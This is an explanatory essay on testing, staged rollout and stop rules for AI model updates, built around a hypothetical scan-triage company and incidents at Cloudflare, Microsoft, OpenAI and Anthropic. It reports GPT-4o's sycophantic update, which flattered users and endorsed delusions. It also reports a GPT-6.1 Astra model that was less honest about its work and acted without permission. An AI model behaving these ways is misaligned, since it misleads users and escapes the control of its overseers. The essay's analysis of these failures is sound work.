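Adding new categories, such as another disease for the scan company's model to recognise, makes the problem harder. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) gave the new categories an artificial bonus during training and removed it afterwards. The old categories got no bonus, so they had to win by a clearer margin during training, which made them harder to dislodge. The model also learned from both the old version and a separately trained new one. On a large set of photographs, negative flips fell from 9.2% to 6.1% with no loss of overall accuracy. Yan and colleagues' methods reduced them only to between 7.2% and 8.1% on the same task. A variant with slightly fewer flips raised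 the overall error rate by more than a percentage point, so pushing flips down as far as possible can do more harm than good.

Another approach is to keep the old version running and use it for risky requests. Sheng and Lu tried this with the 10% of requests most likely to be negative flips, meaning requests the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. In three trials, the better warning signal caught between 29% and 40% of the negative flips, but only one trial showed a clear net gain, because the old model got other requests sent to it wrong. No signal worked best for every task and update. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, so a company choosing one in advance would probably do worse.

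Irankhah and Arif tested combinations of old and new search tools. In one comparison of 3,452 questions, the new tool alone lost relevant results for 97 questions that the old one had handled well. Merging the two rankings reduced this to 23 but also reduced the net gain from 1,177 questions to 873. Keeping every result from both tools avoided these losses but could double the amount of text to read. The scan company could similarly mark a scan as urgent if either version does. In the example, it would then miss only the 30 scans that both versions miss. But the hospitals would have to run two models, and their radiologists would have more scans marked urgent.

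Fewer flips would also make testing cheaper. If the two versions differed on half as many scans, the company would need only half as many test scans for the same margin.

### A sequence of tests

The quickest tests should come first, so that a broken file fails within minutes, before it takes up a radiologist's time. The company first checks the format and size of every file in the package, then loads the package into the same program the hospitals run. It should take the limits for these checks from that program's code. Cloudflare's oversized feature file would have failed a check like this. The company also tries an empty file and one with every entry doubled, to see whether the program rejects them safely.

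Next, the engineers replay past incidents. Whenever a fault reaches a hospital, they save the scans and settings that produced it, along with the correct result, and run every later version on them. They keep these scans out of the training data because a model trained on them could learn the saved cases and still have the fault. A company that makes threat filters should also replay altered versions of old attacks. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updated models that fail on manipulated inputs the old model withstood. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss these failures.

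The next step is the paired comparison, both overall and for each subgroup. Suppose the 10,000 test scans include 1,000 from each of ten hospital groups. In one group, the old version missed 10. The new version catches 4 of those but misses 14 that the old one caught. The group's miss rate doubles from 1% to 2%, although total misses across all ten groups fall from 100 to 80. McNemar's statistic for this group is 10² / 18, or about 5.6, which is significant at the 5% level.

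With ten groups, though, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will cross that threshold by luck. The standard correction is to raise the threshold for each group to a statistic of about 7.9, but then the doubled miss rate would no longer count as significant. That seems backwards for a safety test. The company would do better to keep the lower threshold and treat a result above it as a reason to examine the group's scans. In this case the new version also exceeds the 1.5% limit for a hospital group, so the company can't release it anyway.

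A version that passes can still fail inside a hospital's system. If the old version scored urgency from 0 to 1 and the new one uses 0 to 100, a hospital whose software treats anything above 0.8 as urgent will put nearly every scan at the top of the list. The company can find these faults by installing the version on test copies of several hospitals' systems and following a scan from the scanner to the radiologist's list. It should choose hospitals with different software, because testing ten with the same software would reveal little more than testing one.

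The last test before release is shadow running. The new version receives live scans alongside the old one, and the company records the new version's output, but no radiologist uses it. Kelly and colleagues tested the mammography model this way in their London trial and found that a threshold was badly set.

If 50 hospitals run the new version in shadow mode for two days, it will read 40,000 scans, about 2,000 of them urgent. The company can see on the same day whether the version crashes, runs slowly or marks too many scans as urgent. Counting misses takes longer because someone has to confirm the diagnoses. But radiologists need to review only the scans on which the two versions differ, perhaps 24 of the urgent ones plus some routine ones. This is enough to compare the versions, though it leaves out the urgent scans that both miss. The shadow copy should have its own computer, or a crash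 could stop the version the hospital relies on.

Shadow running can't show how people will respond to the new rankings. A radiologist who finds five false alarms in a row may start to ignore the list, and the company can learn that only after release.

### Changes that work alone and fail together

An update often contains several changes that different engineers have tested separately. Suppose an urgent scan scores 0.05 above the threshold. A new way of cleaning images lowers its score by 0.03, and so does a new set of weights. With either change alone, the scan is still classed as urgent, but with both, it falls 0.01 below the threshold and is classed as routine.

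Testing every combination, called a full-factorial design, reveals such interactions. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses this design for three kinds of instruction to a language model. Testing its 27 combinations on 164 programming problems with five models took 22,140 evaluations. A company with three changes that it can switch on or off has only eight combinations to test, but with ten changes it has 1,024, too many to test every week. It can always test the exact combination it plans to release and, if that fails, remove the changes one at a time to look for the cause.

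Before updating GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, in April 2025, OpenAI tested the combined version but still released a model that was too sycophantic. Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to the signals that reward the model during training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that the memory feature made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI called this an early assessment, so the exact contribution of each change is uncertain.

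Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on stored questions, and its A/B test generally looked good. In the A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of the pre-release tests measured it, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk and had related research under way. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the good test results and released the update.

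According to a *New York Times* investigation quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but others overruled it when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model then validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that it endorsed delusional statements. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and, late that night, changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

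It is hard to say how much harm the April update itself did, because the known cases were not limited to it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the *Times* identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the investigation, mentions worrying emails from users in March, before the update came out.

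OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it could measure them only roughly and the A/B results were good. It also promised to give more weight to its testers' impressions, planned a trial phase for volunteers, and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

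In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over faults of this kind, even though the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model had regressed, being less honest about what it had done and going ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI let the decline in behaviour outweigh the gain in ability in this case, but one cancellation can't show how many subtler regressions still get through.

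### Measuring approval instead of harm

OpenAI's A/B test probably measured what it was designed to measure. Many people like a model that agrees with them, so they rate it well and come back. A larger test would only have made the company more confident in the same wrong decision. OpenAI had also rewarded the model partly for thumbs-up ratings and then used thumbs-up ratings to help judge it, so a model that had learned to win approval without being more helpful would do well in both training and the test.

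The scan company could make the same mistake by asking radiologists to rate each week's ranking. They would probably like a version that marked fewer scans as urgent, because it would give them a shorter list and fewer false alarms. They wouldn't yet have read the urgent scans it had wrongly marked as routine, so their ratings could rise in the same week as the miss rate.

The company can reduce this risk by listing the ways a version could hurt someone and finding a measurement for each one before it looks at any ratings. For sycophancy, it could give the old and new versions the same messages, in which a user states a dangerous false belief, and count the cases where the old version disagrees with the user and the new one agrees. These are negative flips, and the company can analyse them the same way as missed scans. Ratings are still useful for choosing between versions that pass, but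 a high rating should not make up for a failure on one of these tests.

This leaves the harms that nobody thought to list, where the testers' doubts could have helped OpenAI. A company that canceled a release over every vague feeling would rarely release anything, but it could let any tester delay a version for two days and use the time to turn the doubt into a test. A tester who thinks the model has become too agreeable could write a hundred messages in that time and compare the two versions' replies.

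## Choosing the stages of a rollout

Some faults in a version will appear only when hospitals use it, however well the scan company tests it. A staged rollout limits how many hospitals have the version when a fault appears. The company has to choose which hospitals go first, how many join at each stage, how long each stage lasts, and what conditions must be met before the next stage begins.

Suppose a bad version goes first to five hospitals, which detect the fault nine times in ten. Otherwise, it goes on to all 500. On average it reaches 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 500 hospitals, or about 55, instead of 500. Fifty of those 55 come from the cases where the first five hospitals miss the fault. A middle stage of 50 hospitals that caught nine in ten of the remaining bad versions would cut the average to 14, but only if the larger group can detect faults that the first five miss.

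### Who goes first

Software companies often release a new version to their own staff first. *Safe Software Deployment*, a guide by the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024), the FBI and Australia's cyber security centre, recommends this where it suits the product. After planning and testing, the company releases the version to its staff, then to a small canary group, then to a growing share of customers, and uses what it learns to plan the next release. The Australian centre, ASD's ACSC (2024), cited the CrowdStrike outage when it introduced the guide. The guide gives no figures for the size or length of a stage. It leaves each company to set its own standards and adjust them after each release.

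Starting a rollout with staff works only if they use what customers use. InfoQ reports that while the quality of Claude Code was falling, Anthropic's employees were using different builds from the public, and that one of the faults appeared only in stale sessions. Anthropic now wants more of its staff on the public build. The scan company's employees have no patients, so its nearest equivalent to a staff rollout is shadow running, and its first real users have to be hospitals.

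Large teaching hospitals with helpful radiologists and good technical support are an attractive first choice because they would report problems quickly, but they probably have newer scanners than most. Choosing hospitals at random could miss a fault that affects only one of the company's ten hospital groups. Five randomly chosen hospitals would include none from that group 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and 25 would include none about 7% of the time. The company can do better by including five different groups in the first stage and all ten by the second. CISA similarly advises companies to consider differences in hardware, settings and location, as well as the number of devices. National rules may also affect the order.

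### Whether the order is fair

If the same five hospitals always go first, they receive every bad version that passes the tests. In the example above, the other 495 receive one in ten. If the company drew the five at random each time, every hospital would have about an 11% chance of receiving a given bad version. Drawing at random removes nearly all of the extra risk for the usual five and adds about one percentage point for everyone else.

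Keeping the same five hospitals has practical advantages, because their radiologists get used to watching for problems and the company knows their normal miss rates well. A compromise would be a pool of 50 volunteer hospitals from all ten groups, each going first in one release out of ten. Extra technical support would be a better reward for volunteering than a lower price, which would attract the hospitals with the least money. Those hospitals may also have the fewest radiologists to catch a missed scan. The company could also favour hospitals that read their routine scans the same day, because a wrongly ranked scan does less harm there.

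Cloudflare releases new software to its employees' traffic first, then to free customers, and then to everyone else. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) adds that the company updates its least critical groups of customers sooner and more often, and its most critical groups more slowly. Updating free customers early can be justified because they get something in return for the risk. That justification is weaker for visitors to their websites, who haven't agreed to the risk, and it fails for hospital patients. CISA suggests letting customers choose between "Early Access" and "Stable" groups according to the risk they will accept. In a hospital, though, managers make that choice and patients bear the risk, so the managers should at least know when their hospital is in the first group to receive an update.

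### How many cases a stage needs

If a fault affects a share p of cases, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent cases is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Five hospitals together make 2,000 scans a day. If a version crashes on one scan in 1,000, the chance of at least one crash on the first day is 86%. If it crashes on one in 10,000, the chance is 18%, and the company would need about 30,000 scans, or 15 days, to have a 95% chance of seeing a crash.

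The formula used earlier to judge the pipeline from a year of clean releases also limits what a clean stage can show. After n cases with no failure, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 2,000 scans without a crash, that limit is 0.15%, which would mean 300 crashes a day across all 500 hospitals.

The number of cases matters here, not the number of days. A threat filter that handles 10,000 requests a second checks three million in five minutes, which is enough to lower the limit to one in a million. Its provider can therefore use stages that last minutes, while the scan company needs days.

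Missed scans are harder to judge than crashes, because the old version misses some too. To tell a miss rate p₁ from a known rate p₀, the company needs about

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

urgent cases. The 1.645 allows a 5% chance of stopping a sound version by mistake, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a bad one. For rates of 1% and 2%, n is about 790. Five hospitals produce that many urgent cases in eight days, and 25 hospitals in two.

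The company would stop the rollout if it counted 13 or more misses in the 790. A version that misses 2% would reach 13 about 80% of the time. A version that misses 1% would reach it about 6% of the time, so the company should expect to stop about three sound versions a year.

The calculation assumes that the old version would still miss exactly 1% this week. If a flu outbreak has made the scans harder to read, both versions may miss more, and the company could blame the new one. It can avoid this by counting misses over the same days at hospitals that still have the old version. But the comparison rate is then uncertain too, so the company needs about 1,830 urgent cases in each group, which takes more than 18 days with five hospitals in each. If 20 hospitals have the old version instead, the first five would need only about 1,060 cases, which takes 11 days.

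Hospitals' true miss rates also differ. Suppose they typically lie half a percentage point above or below the average. The combined rate at five hospitals might then be unusually high or low, and the eight-day test would take about 13 days to allow for this. With 25 hospitals, the test would still take about two days. The company can remove most of the effect of these differences by comparing each hospital with its own past record.

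Doubts about whether tests are independent can matter even when every test succeeds. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what an assessor can conclude from a run of successes when unsure that each test is independent of the last. In one of its examples, further successes eventually lower the confidence that a cautious assessor can claim, presumably because a long run of successes could also come from tests that repeat one another. This does not happen if the assessor has reason to think that the system may have no faults.

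### Stages for a weekly update

If a new version doubles the miss rate, the company needs about 790 urgent cases to detect the change, whether the version runs at five hospitals or 25. Those cases include about eight extra misses, so the larger group detects the problem sooner without harming more patients. But if a version stops the hospitals' computers, a larger group means more harm, because all 25 hospitals would lose the ranking on the first morning. It therefore makes sense to begin with a very small stage to catch sudden faults, then move quickly to a larger one to find faults that show up only after many cases.

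Soak time is the minimum time a version must run at one stage before it moves to the next. For the weekly scan update, the company might choose these stages:

| Hospitals with the version | Soak time | Urgent scans in the stage | What the stage would probably reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 day | 100 | A crash on one scan in 1,000, or a miss rate of 10% |
| 25 | 2 days | 1,000 | A miss rate of 2% |
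| 150 | 2 days | 6,000 | A miss rate of about 1.35% |
| 500 | Until the next version | 10,000 a day | Rarer faults and smaller increases |

These stages provide much less evidence about any one hospital group. Detecting a doubled miss rate in a single group takes 790 urgent scans from that group. At the 150-hospital stage, only 15 hospitals in each group have the new version, and they produce 300 urgent scans a day, so the company would need nearly three days instead of two.

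The schedule also assumes that radiologists find each missed scan the day it is made. If confirming the diagnoses took three days, each of the first three stages would last three days longer, and a version would take two weeks to reach every hospital. With weekly releases, hospitals would then be running several versions at once, which would make a fault harder to trace. Anthropic had this trouble in early 2026, when its changes to Claude Code reached different slices of traffic on different schedules, so their combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. If confirmation is slow, the scan company should probably release every two weeks.

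Staging also delays improvements. Suppose a new version would cut the miss rate from 1% to 0.8%. Under the schedule in the table, radiologists would be late reading about 86 urgent scans that an immediate release to all 500 hospitals would have ranked correctly. Few weekly updates bring an improvement this large, so the delay usually causes far fewer late reads. In return, staging limits the harm from severe faults. A version that missed half of all urgent scans would cause about 4,900 extra misses a day at 500 hospitals, compared with about 49 at five. The balance is different for an urgent security fix, and shorter stages may be right.

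### What must be true before the next stage

Before a rollout continues to the next stage, the company should check that every hospital in the current stage has used the version, that enough diagnoses have come back, and that the counts are within limits it set in advance. Waiting for the soak time to pass is not enough. The first five hospitals might have installed the version but kept the ranking switched off, and then a day without complaints would not be evidence that the version works. Checking the counts every day instead of once raises the chance of a false alarm, so the company has to allow for that when it sets the limits.

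The company should count misses and false alarms separately. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions if they show when a classifier failed but not which kind of mistake it made. This can happen even when an assessor tries to use the records cautiously.

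A badly chosen check can also let a rollout continue too early. On 30 September 2026, Microsoft was updating gateways that connect customers' networks to its cloud, and an automatic check marked gateways as healthy before they had restored their settings. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), the update then moved on to each gateway's backup, and some customers lost their connection because neither machine was ready. *Statement 36* of the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's guidance to government agencies recommends checking that a new AI service is ready before sending it any traffic.

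In Cloudflare's method, called health-mediated deployment, software releases a change to one group, monitors the network's health, and then continues the rollout or reverses the change without waiting for an engineer. Before November 2025, Cloudflare used this method for new software but not for configuration changes, which reached its whole network in seconds. The faulty feature file spread this way, as did a change to a security tool on 5 December 2025 that stopped traffic to 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes.

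The company then built Snapstone, a system that packages a configuration change and releases it gradually with the same checks. Teams can use it for anything they consider risky, including a data file like the one that failed in November. Teams could already stage configuration changes before Snapstone, but each had to do much of the work itself, and many did not. Cloudflare has also divided Workers, the service that runs its customers' programs, into separate copies for different groups of customers. In one week in April 2026, Cloudflare began more than 50 releases to Workers, often starting one before the last had finished.

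Cloudflare believes the November file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. That seems likely for the new proxy, which crashed. It is less certain for the old proxy, which only gave wrong scores, because a system that monitors crashes and errors would have detected none. For an AI component, the health measurements need to include the component's answers. The scan company could stop a rollout if the share of scans marked urgent moved outside its usual range. It can measure that share within hours, without any diagnoses.

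### How far a clean record supports expansion

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) offers a way to calculate how quickly a rollout can grow, using self-driving vehicles as an example. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle causes no more deaths per mile than the average American driver, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. This is the 3/n rule again, for a rate of about one death in 100 million miles. No company can drive that far before it starts selling vehicles, so the researchers instead calculate how much further the vehicles can go, given their safe operation so far, before the chance of an accident exceeds a chosen limit, such as 5%. They call this distance the confidence horizon.

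The method needs only one judgement from before the rollout, the probability P that the system has no dangerous fault at all. For everything else it assumes the worst. Suppose a faulty system had a chance x of getting through the operation so far without an accident, and the company wants to continue for k times as long. The chance of no accident in that time is

[P + (1 − P) × xᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P) × x]

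The assessor uses whichever value of x makes the result lowest. If P is 0.92 and k is 5, that value is about 0.69, which means a fault had a 69% chance of staying hidden so far and has an 84% chance of causing an accident in the next period. The clean record raises the probability that the system is faultless only from 92% to about 94%, but that is enough to keep the chance of an accident in the next period just under 5%.

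The scan model misses some urgent scans every day, so the method does not apply to its miss rate, but it could apply to a fault that stops a hospital's computer. If five hospitals run a version for eight days without a stoppage, they have 40 hospital-days of safe operation. That supports a step five times as large, which is 200 more hospital-days, or 25 hospitals for eight days. The total of 240 then supports 1,200 more, or 150 hospitals for eight days. The one-week schedule in the table has larger steps, some of them about ten times all the operation before them. For a step of ten times, P has to be 0.93 instead of 0.92.

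That difference is so small because, at such multiples, nearly all the confidence comes from P rather than the clean record. If P were 0.5, the company could continue for just a fifth as long as it already had. It therefore has to justify P carefully, using its tests and experiments with planted faults. Even strong evidence leaves some doubt. Strigini (2025) gives the example of an engineer who is 90% sure that the chance of an accident on each mission is one in ten million, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is one in 100. The overall chance is then about one in 1,000, almost entirely because of that 10% doubt. So a very good test result does not justify skipping the small first stage.

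A confidence horizon measured in operating time covers less calendar time as more users join. With k at 5 and a fixed number of vehicles, one year of safe operation supports five more. If the fleet grows from zero at a constant rate throughout, the first year supports only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, more years. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a company tests five industrial vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. The horizon falls at once from ten years to about ten months. If the company instead adds three a month for the first year, the horizon falls only to about 15 months.

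The calculation depends on three conditions. The system must not change, future use must resemble past use, and there must have been no accident, since even one removes all the method's confidence. For a weekly update, the first condition is the hardest to meet, because version 30's record belongs to a different system from version 31. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much of an old record an assessor can keep after a change. In their example, a car moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then count for about as much as 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less.

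The paper assumes that the car's software stays the same, and leaves updates to future work. The scan company would be unwise to count more than a small part of version 30's record towards version 31, but it can still use the record of earlier releases as evidence about the pipeline.

### Faults that early stages miss

Some faults appear only on large systems. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI installed a new monitoring program on its clusters, the groups of servers that run its products. The program made every server send demanding requests to the software that manages its cluster, so the load grew with the cluster's size. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) explains that the program caused no trouble on a test cluster but overwhelmed most of the large ones. The servers also stored copies of one another's addresses, which hid the damage until the copies expired over the next 20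 minutes. OpenAI applied the change to all its clusters in 29 minutes, and the last ones recovered more than four hours later. The soak time must be longer than the slowest delay of this kind, and an early stage should include one of the largest sites.

Other faults depend on the time of day. On 29 September 2026, Microsoft updated a program behind its hosted AI models in Sweden at the busiest time of day. The update cleared the program's stored data, and together with two other defects this raised traffic to another service to about 20 times its normal level. In its review, Microsoft mentions the timing as one of the causes. It seems better to start a stage at a quiet time and continue it through a full working day, because a fault that needs heavy traffic will stay hidden until the next morning.

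A fault may also depend on an event that does not occur during any stage. Google added a feature to one of its cloud services on 29 May 2025 and released it region by region. According to Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025), the faulty code never ran during that rollout because only a particular policy change could trigger it. That change came on 12 June, and the service failed. The defective code behind Microsoft's outage of November 2026 had been in use since July. Longer soak times are impractical for such faults, because no provider can hold every version back for four months. The provider can instead check which parts of the new code have run during a stage, and deliberately run the rest at one site. For faults that depend on a date, it can set the clock forward on a test copy.

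### When the staging system fails

*Advancing Azure Active Directory availability* (Abdo, 2019) describes how Microsoft updated the service that checked logins for its cloud products and for many other companies' applications. Each change went through internal tests, then to Microsoft's own staff, and then to a slowly growing share of customers. Microsoft called these groups rings and ran automatic health checks between them. The process took more than a week, and engineers could reverse a change at any point. In December 2019, Microsoft was also dividing the service into 50 isolated parts so that a failure would affect no more than about 2% of users.

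Isolating the parts of a service gives little protection when the same system updates all of them. On 28 September 2020, Microsoft released an update to its login service that was meant only for a test ring with no customer data. A hidden defect made the deployment system misread where the update should go and send it to every ring at once. The update crashed the service's software at startup, and 17% of login attempts succeeded in the Americas, compared with 81% in Europe. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft posts root cause analysis for this week's big Microsoft 365 login* (2020) reprints the company's analysis.

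Monitoring detected the problem within five minutes, and after about half an hour the engineers started an automatic rollback. The rollback failed because the same defect had corrupted the records it needed. The engineers had to restore the settings by hand, and most customers could not log in normally until almost three hours after the problem began. CRN's *Six Things To Know About the Latest Microsoft Cloud Outage* reported that Microsoft's preliminary analysis blamed "three separate and unrelated issues", but the later analysis traced both the wrong destination and the failed rollback to one defect. The scan company's safety case treats the small first stage and the rollback as separate protections, but one corrupted file could disable both if they rely on the same list of hospitals and versions.

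The service failed again in March 2021, while Microsoft was still releasing its improvements to the deployment system in stages. Microsoft estimated in its *Notification* about the outage that the finished work would have prevented it. Cloudflare also had an outage on 20 February 2026, caused by a change meant to replace a risky manual process with a safer automatic one (Cloudflare, 2026). Improvements to a staging system are themselves updates, so they also need testing and a small first stage.

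A staged rollout can stop being gradual after a pause, even if the system is working. Microsoft's gateway update of September 2026 was meant to proceed gradually, but a temporary restriction held back a large group of gateways. When the restriction expired, their updates resumed within a short period and overloaded a service that all those gateways needed. Microsoft is changing its system so that paused updates resume in stages.

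The scan company can guard against such failures with a second check that does not depend on the release software. Each hospital's computer could install a new version only if it came with a separate signed permission for that hospital's stage. A different program would issue that permission, and only after someone had approved the previous stage. If a defect then caused the release software to offer the version to all 500 hospitals, only the five with permission would install it. The company should test this regularly by offering a harmless version to every hospital with permission for only five, and counting how many install it.

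## Monitoring, stopping and rolling back

Once the first five hospitals are running a new version, the scan company has to notice any fault, decide whether to stop the rollout, and return the hospitals to a version that works. How fast it can do this depends mostly on how soon evidence of a fault arrives.

### Early and late signals

Some signals arrive within minutes. The company can count crashes, failed downloads and scans that got no score, time each ranking, and track the share of scans that the model marks as urgent. The 25 hospitals in the second stage produce 10,000 scans a day. If the model normally marks 6.1% of them, it will mark about 610, and chance alone will usually keep the number between 560 and 660, so a version that marked 700 would stand out by the end of its first day.

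Misses are confirmed later, when a radiologist reaches the scan in the routine pile, or weeks later if the radiologist also overlooks the finding and the patient comes back. Complaints are also slow, because someone first has to connect a bad result with the model.

An early signal shows that something has changed, but often not whether patients are worse off. A rise in the share of scans marked urgent could come from a flu outbreak, so the company again needs the comparison with hospitals still on the old version. A steady share is only weak reassurance, because it would also stay the same if a version moved 50 urgent scans down the list and 50 harmless ones up.

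The company can get some of the late evidence sooner by running the old version in shadow mode beside the new one. When the two disagree about a scan, a radiologist can review it the same day. If they differ on 1.2% of urgent scans, as in the earlier example, radiologists would review about six urgent scans a day across the 25 hospitals, plus some routine ones.

### Healthy services that give worse answers

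Ordinary monitoring records whether a program replied, how long it took and whether it reported an error. A language model that gives a poor answer at normal speed appears normal on all three measures. Anthropic's faults in August and September 2025 were largely of this kind.

On 5 August, Anthropic began misrouting some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers it had set up for an upcoming feature that handles much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change misrouted many more, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected much more severely, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

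Suppose 5% of answers are normally poor, but 15% are poor when requests go to the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the overall rate would rise only to 5.08%, which hardly any test would detect. If 16% were misrouted, it would rise to 6.6%. A provider that counted poor answers separately for each type of server would see the difference between 15% and 5% from the start, if it had enough graded answers from each.

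The second fault came from a wrong setting that Anthropic deployed on 25 August. It occasionally made the model produce out-of-place characters, such as Thai in the middle of an English answer. The third fault arose when Anthropic removed a workaround it had added in December 2024 for a bug that sometimes discarded the most probable next word. Anthropic rewrote the code in late August 2025 and removed the workaround, believing that it had fixed the cause. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. Without it, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

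Anthropic had released these changes to canary groups first, but its evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. Each fault had different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on live systems. A test before release could not have caught the misrouting on 29 August, because the company changed the balance of traffic weeks after the original fault.

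*Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) quotes Anthropic's notice from the time, which attributed 56.5 hours of problems with Opus 4.1 to new serving software. By then Anthropic had reversed the change for Opus 4.1 and was starting to do so for Opus 4. The dates of the problems match those of the stray characters, which kept appearing in Sonnet 4's answers until 2 September, five days after they had stopped in Opus. When a provider finds a fault in one product, it should immediately check every other product that received the same change.

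### Three changes to Claude Code

The decline in Claude Code in spring 2026 also had three causes, which Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* sets out.

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Faster answers that users found less intelligent |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | A forgetful, repetitive assistant |
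| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

The first two problems overlapped for nearly two weeks, and the third began six days after the company fixed the second, so a user who complained throughout could have been describing all three.

Anthropic made the first change deliberately, because at the high setting the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. The company added notices showing users how to change the setting, but most stayed on the default. Anthropic now says the change was the wrong trade-off. Better monitoring would not have been enough, because the company also had to find out how much quality its users would give up for speed.

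The second change was meant to save money by deleting the model's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software deleted older reasoning again at every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by the company's own staff. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from engineers trying to reproduce it, who needed more than a week to find the cause.

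This bug probably did leave an early signal. Each deletion also prevented the system from reusing stored text from the previous request, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A provider can count these failures within hours, without judging any answers. A sudden rise would have been a good reason to look at the change, although it would not have shown that the model was forgetting things.

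The third change was an instruction to the model to keep its text between actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested the instruction for several weeks and found no decline. Later, while investigating the complaints, it removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of them showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Running that evaluation before release could therefore have revealed the harm that the company's original tests missed.

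Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep studying the effect of individual lines. It will add a soak period, more evaluations and a gradual rollout for any change that might trade away intelligence. These rules would probably have caught the instruction to write less, but they might not have caught the bug in the second change, because the engineers made that change to save money and had no reason to expect a loss of intelligence. A safer rule would cover every change to what the model receives, whatever its purpose.

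Anthropic also gave the faulty code to its models for review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the related code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the company already knew the code contained a bug, and it did not report how many false alarms Opus 4.7 would raise on correct code.

### Deciding when to stop

A stop rule is a condition that halts a rollout as soon as the results meet it. The company should set the condition in advance because engineers can nearly always think of an innocent explanation for one bad day. For crashes, the rule can be simple, such as stopping if more than one scan in 1,000 gets no score.

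Missed scans need more care, because the company will want to check the count every day. A single test at the 5% level stops a sound version 5% of the time. Ten looks at accumulating data, each at the 5% level, give about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. (The chance would be 40% if each test used separate data.) With 52 releases a year, the company would stop about ten sound versions, compared with two or three if it tested each release once. Engineers who get a false alarm every five weeks may start to ignore the rule.

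The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s with the sequential probability ratio test, which allows a look after every case. The company keeps a running score that starts at zero and measures how much better a 2% miss rate explains the results than a 1% miss rate does. Each urgent scan changes the score by one of two amounts:

- a miss adds ln(0.02 / 0.01), or 0.693
- a correct ranking subtracts 0.010, because ln(0.98 / 0.99) is −0.010

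One miss therefore counts as much as about 68 correct rankings. If the company tolerates a 5% chance of stopping a sound version and a 20% chance of accepting a bad one, it stops the rollout when the score rises above ln(0.80 / 0.05), or 2.77, and accepts the version when the score falls below ln(0.20 / 0.95), or −1.56. It keeps counting while the score is between those limits.

Two versions might go through the first stages like this:

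| Urgent scans so far | Sound version: misses | Score | Bad version: misses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (end of day 1) | 1 | −0.31 | 2 | 0.39 |
| 600 (end of day 2) | 5 | −2.57 | 13 | 3.05 |

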